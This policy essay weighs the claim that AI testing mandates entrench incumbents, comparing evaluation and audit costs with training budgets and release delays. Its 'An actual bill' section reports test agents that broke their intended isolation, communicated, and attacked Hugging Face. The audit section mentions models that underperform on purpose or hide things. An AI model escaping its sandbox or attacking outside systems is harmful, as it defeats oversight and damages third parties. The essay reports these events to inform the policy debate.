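# Replies to the claim that AI testing mandates entrench incumbents

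## What does the entrenchment claim say, and what must a reply answer?

Lawmakers in the United States are considering laws that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A common objection is that these laws would entrench *incumbents* (the established leading developers) by protecting them from *entrants* (firms trying to join the leaders). An incumbent can afford the testing, but an entrant may not be able to. Supporters reply that testing is cheap compared with training a model, that the laws cover only firms that are already large, and that newcomers such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached the frontier anyway. The strength of these replies depends heavily on what a given law requires.

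### Evaluations and the duties built on them

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described the usual method in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Evaluators define a behaviour they do not want, such as helping a non-expert design a chemical weapon, then try to draw it out of the model with a range of hand-made techniques. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted evaluations of controllability, meaning how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends, and whether it keeps refusing harmful requests when someone works hard to get round the refusal. They considered the methods immature and hoped the field would make them more standardised and cheaper to run.

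The lightest legal duty is a *transparency duty*, which requires the developer to publish its safety plans and test results but does not prescribe which tests to run. One example is California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that it requires the largest developers to make their safety protocols for frontier models public.

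A *testing mandate* requires a developer to evaluate its model, or to have someone else evaluate it, before or after release. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill of this type in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each lab and its models. The lab could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

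Under an *approval regime*, also known as licensing, nobody may release a model until an authority consents, as with medicines. Anderljung and colleagues cited that example when they sketched a licence that developers would earn by showing they had met a set of safety standards. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

These duties burden a developer in different ways. Publishing a protocol takes staff time, a testing mandate adds the price of the tests, and an approval regime adds waiting and the risk of refusal. So if SB 53 turns out to have driven nobody from the market, that is no evidence that licensing would be harmless. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, reports that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to American air routes, never approved a new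 trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. That record is damning, but it depended on the board's power to refuse entry, so it is no evidence that publication or testing duties would keep firms out.

### How a cost that falls on everyone can favour the largest firm

The strongest version of the claim depends only on testing having a *fixed cost*, one that stays the same whatever the size of the firm. It doesn't require a conspiracy or even a bad law. Much safety testing seems to have this kind of cost. Checking whether a model can help with bioweapons takes about the same work whether ten thousand people will use the model or a hundred million.

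In a hypothetical case, a testing law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for an incumbent with $10 billion in annual sales, but 10% for an entrant with $100 million. If the entrant's profit margin was 8%, it now runs at a loss and can look for more capital, raise its prices, or leave the market.

Suppose the entrant leaves and its $100 million in sales all go to one incumbent, which keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit. That incumbent gains $40 million from a law that costs it $10 million. Accepting a burden because it hurts competitors more is called *raising rivals' costs*. But if five incumbents split the customers equally, each gains $8 million, which is less than the law costs it, so none of them should want the law unless they expect the entrant to grow. If the entrant had been on course for $1 billion in sales, its departure would be worth $80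 million a year to each of them. Incumbents therefore have the strongest motive to use the law against rivals that look likely to become large, which in AI means those approaching the frontier.

### Who gets the rules they want

The usual starting point on whether firms that want such a rule can get it is George Stigler, a University of Chicago economist who argued in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This idea is now called *regulatory capture*, the bending of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, over the public. Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. They describe regulation in his theory as a product like any other, which firms can obtain from government and use as a barrier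 against potential competitors.

The mechanism depends on organisation, because someone has to pay lobbyists, finance campaigns and offer jobs to departing officials. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small, concentrated group does this better than a scattered one. A handful of producers may each stand to gain millions from a rule, and although consumers may lose more in total, each loses only a few dollars and has little reason to find out why.

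Stigler put this too strongly. An essay in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of his article lists five core weaknesses, starting with overclaiming, and its first example is the famous line about industry benefit. Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition, has a softer version that suits testing laws better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still hold back competition. For example, proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and established firms can bear the expense far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but on this account its costs led many smaller banks to close or sell. A critic who follows Peltzman can grant that AI testing prevents harm and still object to its effect on the market.

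Stigler's theory leaves little room for people who want a rule because they believe in it. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) includes them. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed the cost of proposed federal regulations. He was surprised to find that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on principle and lobby for them openly. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut the legal competition for a day. The two groups need not conspire or even speak to each other. Yandle thought the arrangement worked best where the public already had a large worry that the rule appeared to address.

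This model is easy to overuse, and Yandle himself called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. It helps explain how a rule wins support, but it cannot show whether the rule is good, since Sunday closing might reduce drinking however much the bootleggers earn. A company's support for a law also does not prove that the company profits from it.

### The charge against AI developers

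In 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applied Yandle's model to AI. In its account, the Baptists are safety advocates, many of whom R Street accepts are sincere, and the bootleggers are the leading developers, who act for competitive reasons. R Street notes that leadership at the frontier has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. Such a market is *contestable*, meaning that new firms can realistically enter it, so incumbents have to keep improving or lose customers. R Street argues that firms under this pressure may seek government protection from competition. They may also act defensively, because they expect regulation anyway and would rather help write it.

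Incumbents have an opportunity to shape the rules because lawmakers depend on industry expertise to understand AI systems. Firms can therefore influence the legal definitions that decide who bears the cost. Large firms have also already paid for their political operations, while the entrepreneurs who might enter in five years have no lobbyist. R Street concludes that private governance may serve AI better than public rules. It describes a plausible motive and opportunity for incumbents, but it identifies no AI law whose costs have pushed an entrant out.

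The philosopher Thomas Metcalf gave a related warning in a 2025 paper, *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites it for the conditions that make AI and other high-tech industries especially prone to capture: rapid innovation, knowledge that firms have and regulators lack, and concentrated resources. AI meets all of these conditions, but it would meet them whether or not any capture had occurred, so they make capture more likely without showing that a particular rule resulted from it.

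Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, argues that dominant firms promote standards that mirror their own internal practices and present them as best practice, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. His main example is California's 2018 consumer privacy law. Legislators rushed to pass it to head off a ballot initiative, using some language from lobbyists, and the industry worked to shape the bill rather than defeat it. In its own impact assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. Dickinson also grants that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights, which makes it a good illustration of Peltzman's point. But it differs considerably from a duty on AI developers because it imposed burdens on businesses generally.

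The accusation turned into a public quarrel in October 2025. David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He also said the company was chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The dispute seems to have grown out of Anthropic's support for SB 53. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack perplexing and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that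 startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us."

The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could want startups that build products on its models to succeed and still want those that train competing models to fail. The exemption is the more serious answer. The behaviour of the other incumbents also counts against Sacks's theory. If SB 53 shielded the leading developers from competition, they should have welcomed it, yet Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly. OpenAI said after the bill had passed that it could live with it. Perhaps the others preferred no law at all because that would cost them even less, but this would be ordinary dislike of regulation and would not fit well with the idea that incumbents seek rules to keep rivals out.

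By August 2026 Sacks had left the White House post and was repeating the charge against a heavier form of regulation. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports his warning that a regulatory agency for AI, which he compared to the offices that license American drivers, would leave models in long queues for testing and approval. Sacks gave the warning in an argument that followed a post by Amodei. Replying to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei had written that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn sides with Amodei. He concedes that big firms probably find compliance easier, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation. The comparison is weak, because a restaurant doesn't need a data centre, while the AI market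 is expensive to enter even before regulation. The queues Sacks describes would come from an approval regime, which SB 53 does not create. His 2026 warning therefore doesn't support the 2025 accusation, and pointing out that SB 53 is mild doesn't answer the warning.

### Four claims in one

The critics' case contains four claims that people often run together:

1. Compliance costs more than an entrant can bear.
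2. The duties reach small firms.
3. The frontier would otherwise be open to newcomers.
4. Incumbents will shape the rules.

A law keeps an entrant out by cost alone only if the cost is high, it falls on the entrant, and the entrant would have had a chance without it. Disproving any one of these conditions is enough to show that a particular law, as written, does not entrench incumbents through its costs. The other two may still hold, so a change in the law or the market could make the claim true.

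Even if defenders show that the tests cost a tiny fraction of a training run, the law may still cover small firms, and the approval process may still be slow. If a threshold exempts every small firm, a successful entrant will still outgrow the exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor, so the threshold only postpones the question of whether it can afford to comply.

The defenders' replies start to conflict over whether newcomers can reach the frontier. A mandate can only keep out newcomers who could otherwise enter, so if the price of chips already excludes them, a testing law takes little from them. But if DeepSeek's entry shows that newcomers have a chance, it supports what the critics assume, and R Street cites DeepSeek's R1 model to make that point. If a newcomer can enter cheaply, the same tests also take a larger share of its budget than of an incumbent's. Anyone who argues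 both that testing is trivial beside the enormous cost of training and that newcomers can train for little has to show that both claims are true of the same firm.

None of this refutes the claim about shaping the rules, because that claim concerns what the law may become. A statute with cheap tests and a generous threshold can later be amended to require expensive tests or lower the threshold, on the advice of the firms that know most about testing. Supporters of regulation have conceded the danger. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise, and that its designers should actively combat this. Companies can also use their influence to get lighter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged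 the company's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing federal bill, and thought it read like business interests winning out over safety. Obtaining a weaker law may well be a form of regulatory capture, but it does not raise rivals' costs.

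## How much does testing cost next to training a frontier model?

Critics say that compliance costs more than a new entrant can afford. Supporters of testing mandates usually reply that testing costs a very small percentage of what it costs to train the model. Both costs have risen since supporters first made this comparison, and the cost of testing depends heavily on how thorough the tests have to be.

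### Wilson's $235,000

Claudia Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, gave an early and simple version of the argument. She was then a senior policy analyst at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. She put a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations at about $235,000 and compared it with estimated training costs for two models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4:

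- Gemini: $235,000 ÷ $191 million = 0.12%
- GPT-4: $235,000 ÷ $78 million = 0.30%

Wilson concluded that testing was too cheap to slow innovation or lead to regulatory capture. She agreed that the market was becoming concentrated, but blamed the cost of training, and pointed to three startups (Inflection AI, Adept and Character AI) that larger companies had effectively absorbed.

The article doesn't break down the $235,000, but it gives three examples of evaluations. In red-teaming, a team plays the part of malicious users. A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a dangerous task when the model helps them. An automated benchmark is code that scores the model on a fixed set of problems. A benchmark costs little to rerun, while an uplift study needs participants, supervisors and a comparison group. So $235,000 might buy all three evaluations for one kind of risk, or only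 benchmarks for several kinds.

Wilson called her calculation "back-of-the-napkin math" and argued that a large error wouldn't change the conclusion. That seems right for the companies she had in mind. The tests would have to cost $780,000, more than three times her figure, to reach 1% of GPT-4's training cost, and $3.9 million, about 17 times her figure, to reach 5%.

The calculation covers less than the policy it is used to defend, though. Wilson wanted Congress to allow the release of the most powerful models only if they passed certain tests or their developers dealt with the risks. This is close to an approval regime, and the $235,000 doesn't include the cost of fixing a model that fails or of the delay.

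### What an audit buys

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gave more detailed prices. It proposed a system of *third-party audits*, in which an independent organisation assesses a developer's models or safety practices, and described four levels of audit. At the lowest level, the auditors trust most of what the company tells them, and at the highest they assume that it may be trying to deceive them.

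1. Limited assurance costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of one model, with its safety filters on and off. They run their own private tests for abilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons, do some red-teaming, and read a limited set of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard methods bring out. They will probably miss abilities that take sophisticated prompting to reveal, and they can't detect deliberate concealment.
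2. Moderate assurance costs about $1 million or more and takes months. The auditors see some of the model's internal workings, along with training and testing logs, and interview staff. They repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, look for signs that the model underperforms on purpose, and check that the audited model is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results.
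3. High assurance lasts for years. The auditors have full access to every model, monitor the company continuously and may examine any system or decision. They should catch most concealment, including any large training run that the company has not disclosed.
4. Very high assurance adds inspections of the hardware and several independent teams. It should be strong enough to verify a treaty, for example between the United States and China.

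Brundage and colleagues expect levels 3 and 4 to cost several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Brundage and colleagues offer these prices "with very high uncertainty". The prices for levels 3 and 4, the top two, are the least certain because nobody could carry out such audits in January 2026. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. The level 1 estimates are better supported because evaluators had already run pilots. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they should know the market, but they also have some reason to want audits to look affordable.

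Level 1 resembles the package that Wilson priced and costs between 1.3 and 2.6 times as much, so her figure looks low but of the right order of magnitude. But an audit doesn't replace the developer's own tests. Level 2 auditors repeat some of the company's evaluations, so the company must already have paid for the originals. Audits also go out of date. A level 1 audit covers one system, so a developer that releases six models a year might need six audits, which would cost $3.6 million at the top price.

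### An actual bill

One investigation in 2026 gives an actual figure for evaluators' time instead of a forecast. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, with agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a separate company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits, partly because OpenAI's first datasets were incomplete.

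METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review. The three investigators couldn't read all this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The computing therefore came to 1.7 times Wilson's figure for a whole set of evaluations, not counting salaries. This was an inquiry into an unusually complicated incident, so the amount isn't a fair price for a routine pre-release test. OpenAI also probably spent less than $400,000 to provide the access, since it sells that access at a markup. Still, the case suggests that the cost of checking AI agents' work can grow with the amount of work they do, even when the number of investigators stays small.

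Running an existing test can be very cheap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British government finding from March 2026 that one full attempt by a model to break into a simulated company network cost about £65. It also describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The testers gave the model ten attempts at a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, and published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. At £65 each, ten attempts would cost £650.

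So the main expense seems to be designing tests and interpreting their results. Developers can share the cost of design, because a test built for one model will often work on another. Governments can also pay for it, as they did with Kimi K3. A developer may then pay much less than the full cost of testing.

### The paperwork

A mandate also takes staff time to write the safety protocol, keep test records and report incidents. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimated this burden for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then a bill in committee. Will Rinehart, who opposed the bill, asked leading language models to read it and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about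 2,000 hours a year, so even the highest answer is less than one and a half full-time jobs.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) had tried the method three months earlier on rules that already had official estimates. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers. One of the rules, a California privacy rule, requires businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data. The state's economists expected this to take 120 hours of work in the first year, while Claude and Grok estimated between 400 and 580 hours and ChatGPT between 90 and 250. Rinehart took the generally higher estimates as a sign that officials underestimate compliance costs.

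He may be right, but the comparison can't confirm it. It doesn't include the hours companies actually spent, so when a language model's estimate differs from a state economist's, either could be wrong. The models' estimates also differed by a factor of four for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed for developers of advanced AI. Claude's estimate for the first year was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280.

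Rinehart's official figure for that rule, 333 hours, comes from dividing the department's estimate of 5,000 total hours a year by 15 companies. The department had estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies, so dividing by 15 gives the lowest possible burden for each. If the rule had covered five companies, each would have faced 1,000 hours, close to Claude's answer, so the apparent underestimate may come entirely from dividing by 15.

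Rinehart calls all these estimates "heroic" and says the models' answers are not definitive. He also has good reasons to distrust the official ones. Three trade associations told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. In 2018, Congress's auditors reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found errors in both directions, including one overestimate of more than 12 million hours. Neither of the official estimates Rinehart used covers the work of testing a model, so they are only a rough guide to what a mandate would require.

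California's economists used an average wage of $56.40 an hour for the privacy assessments. At that wage, the estimated hours for RAISE would cost between about $60,000 and $158,000 in the first year. Frontier developers pay their staff much more than that. At $1,000 an hour, a steep rate even for an outside lawyer, the highest estimate comes to $2.8 million. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the first-year cost would be at most 2.8% of a model's training cost at $1,000 an hour, and less than 0.2% at California's wage.

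New York later amended the bill, so these hours are for an earlier version than the one that became law. They also look too low to include the testing and regular outside audits that the bill required when Rinehart wrote about it. It seems safest to treat them as a guess at the time needed for paperwork and to add the price of audits separately.

### What training costs now

The leading developers don't publish what each model cost to train, so outsiders have to estimate it. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. By these estimates, the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart covers only models that Epoch AI has estimates for, so a costlier run may be missing. A figure of $500 million for one frontier run in 2026 fits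 this range, but it is an assumption, not the known cost of any model.

The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Before it, a developer pays for experiments, generating training data, and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went on the final runs of the models it released. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, with budgets of $141 million and $216 million over a year, spent about 23% and 12% on final runs.

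Salaries add to this cost. Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

The ratio changes by up to ten times depending on whether training cost means the final run or the whole development budget. Wilson used the final run, which makes testing look relatively expensive and so is less favorable to her argument. The whole development budget is the better measure for an entrant that has to do its own experiments. An entrant that copies methods the leaders have proved can skip many of these experiments, so its final run may be closer to its full cost. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax spent a larger share of its budget on final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was about the same as OpenAI's.

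The best recent figure for a frontier development budget comes from press reports, used by Epoch AI, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Its total spending on computing has since grown. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's filing for a stock market listing that computing cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

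These 2026 totals include the cost of running models for customers, so they shouldn't be counted as training costs in the ratio. But even if Anthropic now spent only a tenth of its total on developing models, that would be about $4 billion a year, roughly the same as in 2025.

### The ratio with newer numbers

The table divides each testing price by each of three training costs: Wilson's figure for Gemini, the assumed $500 million for a 2026 run, and Anthropic's $4.1 billion for 2025. It uses the top of the price range for level 1, and $5 million a year for the "several million" at levels 3 and 4.

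| Testing | Gemini, $191 million | 2026 run, $500 million | Anthropic in 2025, $4.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson's evaluations, $235,000 | 0.12% | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| Level 1 audit, $600,000 | 0.31% | 0.12% | 0.015% |
| Level 2 audit, $1 million | 0.52% | 0.20% | 0.024% |
| Level 3 or 4 audit, $5 million a year | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.12% |

A level 1 audit of a 2026 model costs $600,000, or 0.12% of the $500 million cost of training. Wilson found the same percentage for Gemini, and it hasn't changed because testing and training costs have both risen about two and a half times.

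As a deliberately expensive case, suppose a developer releases six models in a year and pays the top price for a level 1 audit of each ($3.6 million in total). It also pays for continuous level 3 auditing ($5 million) and for the highest estimate of the RAISE paperwork at $1,000 an hour ($2.8 million). The total of $11.4 million is slightly more than the $10 million a year in the hypothetical testing law described earlier, and is 0.28% of what Anthropic spent on training in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $62 million a day on computing, so $11.4 million would have covered less than five hours of it.

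Testing costs far less than the ordinary uncertainty in the price of training. When Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training runs, they had to allow for a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and the higher price doubles the cost of a run. A company that can pay either price will not abandon a frontier model because testing adds a fraction of a percent, so the cost reply succeeds for developers that spend at this level.

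The argument that testing costs little next to training is weaker for developers that spend less. A $600,000 audit would be 0.4% of MiniMax's research computing budget, and a larger share for any developer that trains as cheaply as DeepSeek is said to have done.

### Which cost is rising faster?

Wilson expected testing to become cheaper relative to training, because forecasts put the cost of training runs at $1 billion by 2027. The forecasts rested on a steady trend in the cost of a frontier model's final training run, which Epoch AI found had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. Poleg charts a tenfold rise since GPT-4, or about 2 times a year, which is at the bottom of that range. Woodward and Rogoyski give 2 to 3.5 times a year, but they appear to take this rate from the same Epoch AI research, so it adds little independent support.

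Spending on computing of all kinds is growing faster, by a factor of about 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. But much of this growth comes from serving more customers, so it is weak evidence about the cost of training.

Nobody seems to have tracked the price of testing in the same way. The closest thing to a trend comes from two figures: Wilson's $235,000 in November 2024, and the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for level 1 14 months later, which is 1.3 to 2.6 times as high. Training costs growing 2.0 to 2.4 times a year would become 2.2 to 2.8 times as high over the same period. Taken at face value, the price of testing has grown more slowly than training costs or at about the same rate. But the comparison is weak because the two testing prices come from different people and describe somewhat different services.

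Testing appears to be getting more expensive quickly. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that tests able to measure a model's hacking skills properly are becoming too expensive to build, because larger tests use more and more computing power. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Current spending may therefore understate what thorough testing would cost. The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that thorough testing will cost more, since the attack began inside a test and anyone who tests such models will need stronger isolation than OpenAI had.

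Brundage and colleagues expect automation to help lower the cost of audits, along with spreading the cost of the initial tools over many audits. But they think it may become appropriate to use more computing power on audits as the consequences of missing something grow, which could cancel the savings.

For a frontier developer, a level 1 audit would remain a small fraction of training costs for years, even if its price rose faster than those costs. If the price of the audit tripled every year while training costs doubled, the ratio of audit price to training costs would grow by half each year. Starting from 0.12%, it would take a little more than five years to reach 1%.

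A change in the law could raise the cost much faster than that. If a legislature first required level 1 audits and later required level 3, the annual price for a developer with one model would immediately become 8 to 17 times as high, whatever had happened to the cost of training.

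## Which costs does that comparison leave out?

A $600,000 audit is a trivial expense for a company that can pay $500 million for a training run. Critics of testing mandates worry more about companies with much less money, and about costs other than the evaluator's fee. For example, a month's wait for permission to release a model can cost far more than the tests.

### The entrant's budget

The table compares three testing costs with a firm's total annual spending. The smallest cost is Wilson's $235,000. A level 2 audit costs about $1 million, and $3 million would pay for five level 1 audits at the top price.

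| Test bill | Budget of $20 million | Budget of $100 million | Budget of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $235,000 | 1.2% | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| $1 million | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $3 million | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |

Any cutoff for a negligible cost is somewhat arbitrary, but 1% of a firm's budget seems reasonable. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. A single law that took 1% of a firm's whole budget would therefore cost about as much as all those tasks together.

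By that standard, a firm that spends $1 billion a year can ignore all three bills. A firm that spends $100 million reaches the threshold with a $1 million bill, and one that spends $20 million exceeds it even with Wilson's cheap package. For that last firm, a $3 million bill equals almost eight weeks of total spending.

Defenders can reply that a law on frontier models is unlikely to cover a firm with $20 million. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with at least 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a training run's size), and O'Keefe and Frazier put the price of such a run at roughly $100 million in 2023. That price falls as chips improve, so whether small firms stay exempt depends on how a law sets its thresholds. The middle column is harder for defenders to answer, because some real competitors have budgets close to it. MiniMax's research computing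 budget, for example, was $141 million.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) also shows compliance taking a smaller share of investment for larger models. It estimates that the strictest draft of the European Union's AI Act would have cost developers 0.07% of their investment in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and 1.34% for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The larger model cost 33 times as much to build but only 1.7 times as much to bring into compliance.

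The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended tougher rules. It made several cautious assumptions, including San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first. But it assumed that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, about half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022, so staff make up two-thirds of the €61 million investment in the smaller model. If an entrant spent only €10 million on staff, compliance would cost almost 3% of its investment.

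Critics also sometimes overstate how much more regulation costs small firms per employee. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an essay against industry-funded regulation of AI, cites a 2010 study for the US Small Business Administration. The study estimated that federal rules cost firms with fewer than 20 employees $10,585 per employee, and firms with more than 500 employees $7,755. The essay concedes that these numbers are contested. Even if they are right, the gap is only 36%. If the cost per firm were fixed, a firm of 20 would pay 25 times as much per employee as a firm of 500. Most regulatory costs seem to grow with the firm. Testing costs do so only to the extent that larger developers release more models, so they are probably closer to fixed than most regulatory costs.

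### Thirty days of waiting

Suppose an entrant spends $10 million a month and a regulator holds its finished model for 30 days. The entrant keeps paying for staff and chips while the new model earns nothing, so the wait costs it about $10 million, over forty times Wilson's $235,000 test bill. The test bill is 0.2% of the entrant's yearly spending of $120 million, while the wait is more than 8%.

The true loss could be lower or higher. Engineers can spend the month on the next model, so not all of the money is wasted. But a rival may release something better in the meantime, or investors may hold back their next payment until the model is out. An incumbent also loses a month, and probably more money, but it still earns revenue from its older models.

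A 30-day wait is realistic. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to which leading developers would send their models up to 30 days before release. Passing its assessment could later become compulsory for the American market. Tech Trenches argues that the wait, and the staff needed to manage it, would be negligible for a large developer but prohibitive for every smaller one.

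However, sending a model to evaluators 30 days before release does not necessarily delay the release by 30 days, because the developer has other work to do first, such as running its own safety checks and preparing the product for customers. Testing adds a delay only if it ends after that work does. If the entrant needs three weeks for ordinary release work and the evaluators need four, starting on the same day, the tests delay the release by one week. That delay costs about $2.3 million, which is still ten times the test bill. If the evaluators can start a week earlier on a nearly finished version, there is no delay.

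The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes some of this overlap. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted the code to help developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it run lighter tests, often automated, at chosen points during development, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power. They must complete a full risk assessment before release but need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

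Outside evaluations are harder to fit into a release schedule. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that the time outside evaluators get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Two evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week. The EU code recommends at least 20 business days, according to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. To follow that recommendation, a developer that usually gives evaluators one week would have to share its model three weeks earlier or release it three weeks later. Charnock and colleagues warn that longer evaluations can disrupt release schedules and take up the developer's staff time.

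Overlap also weakens safety testing, because the earlier the evaluators start, the more the model may change after they have tested it. Some tests also take too long to fit into a release window. A level 2 audit takes months, so it avoids delay only if the auditors work alongside the developer during training. If the tests uncover a serious problem, the release has to wait anyway, as it should.

### Faster approval for established firms

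Waiting is a bigger problem under an approval regime, because the developer can't release until the regulator decides. Cole Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard, designed such a regime in *Certified Safe* (2024), based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to meet them. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing a release.

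Salvador supports approval but grades the challenges to it from "shallow" to "deep". He accepts that approval can favour older and larger producers even if nobody has captured the regulator. Firms that submit many products are likely to wait less and need less evidence, and small firms may not be able to afford the process. He still calls the burden on small firms and entrants a shallow challenge. Few small firms would be involved because only the largest projects would need approval, and the regulator could give entrants extra help, as well as subsidies funded by industry fees.

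Salvador considers delay separately and calls it a deep challenge. He judges that no AI developer's lead lasts longer than a year, so the industry may tolerate very little waiting. Experience could shorten the process. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Even 11 months would use up nearly all of a one-year lead, although he points out that most experiments on AI models take much less time than a clinical trial.

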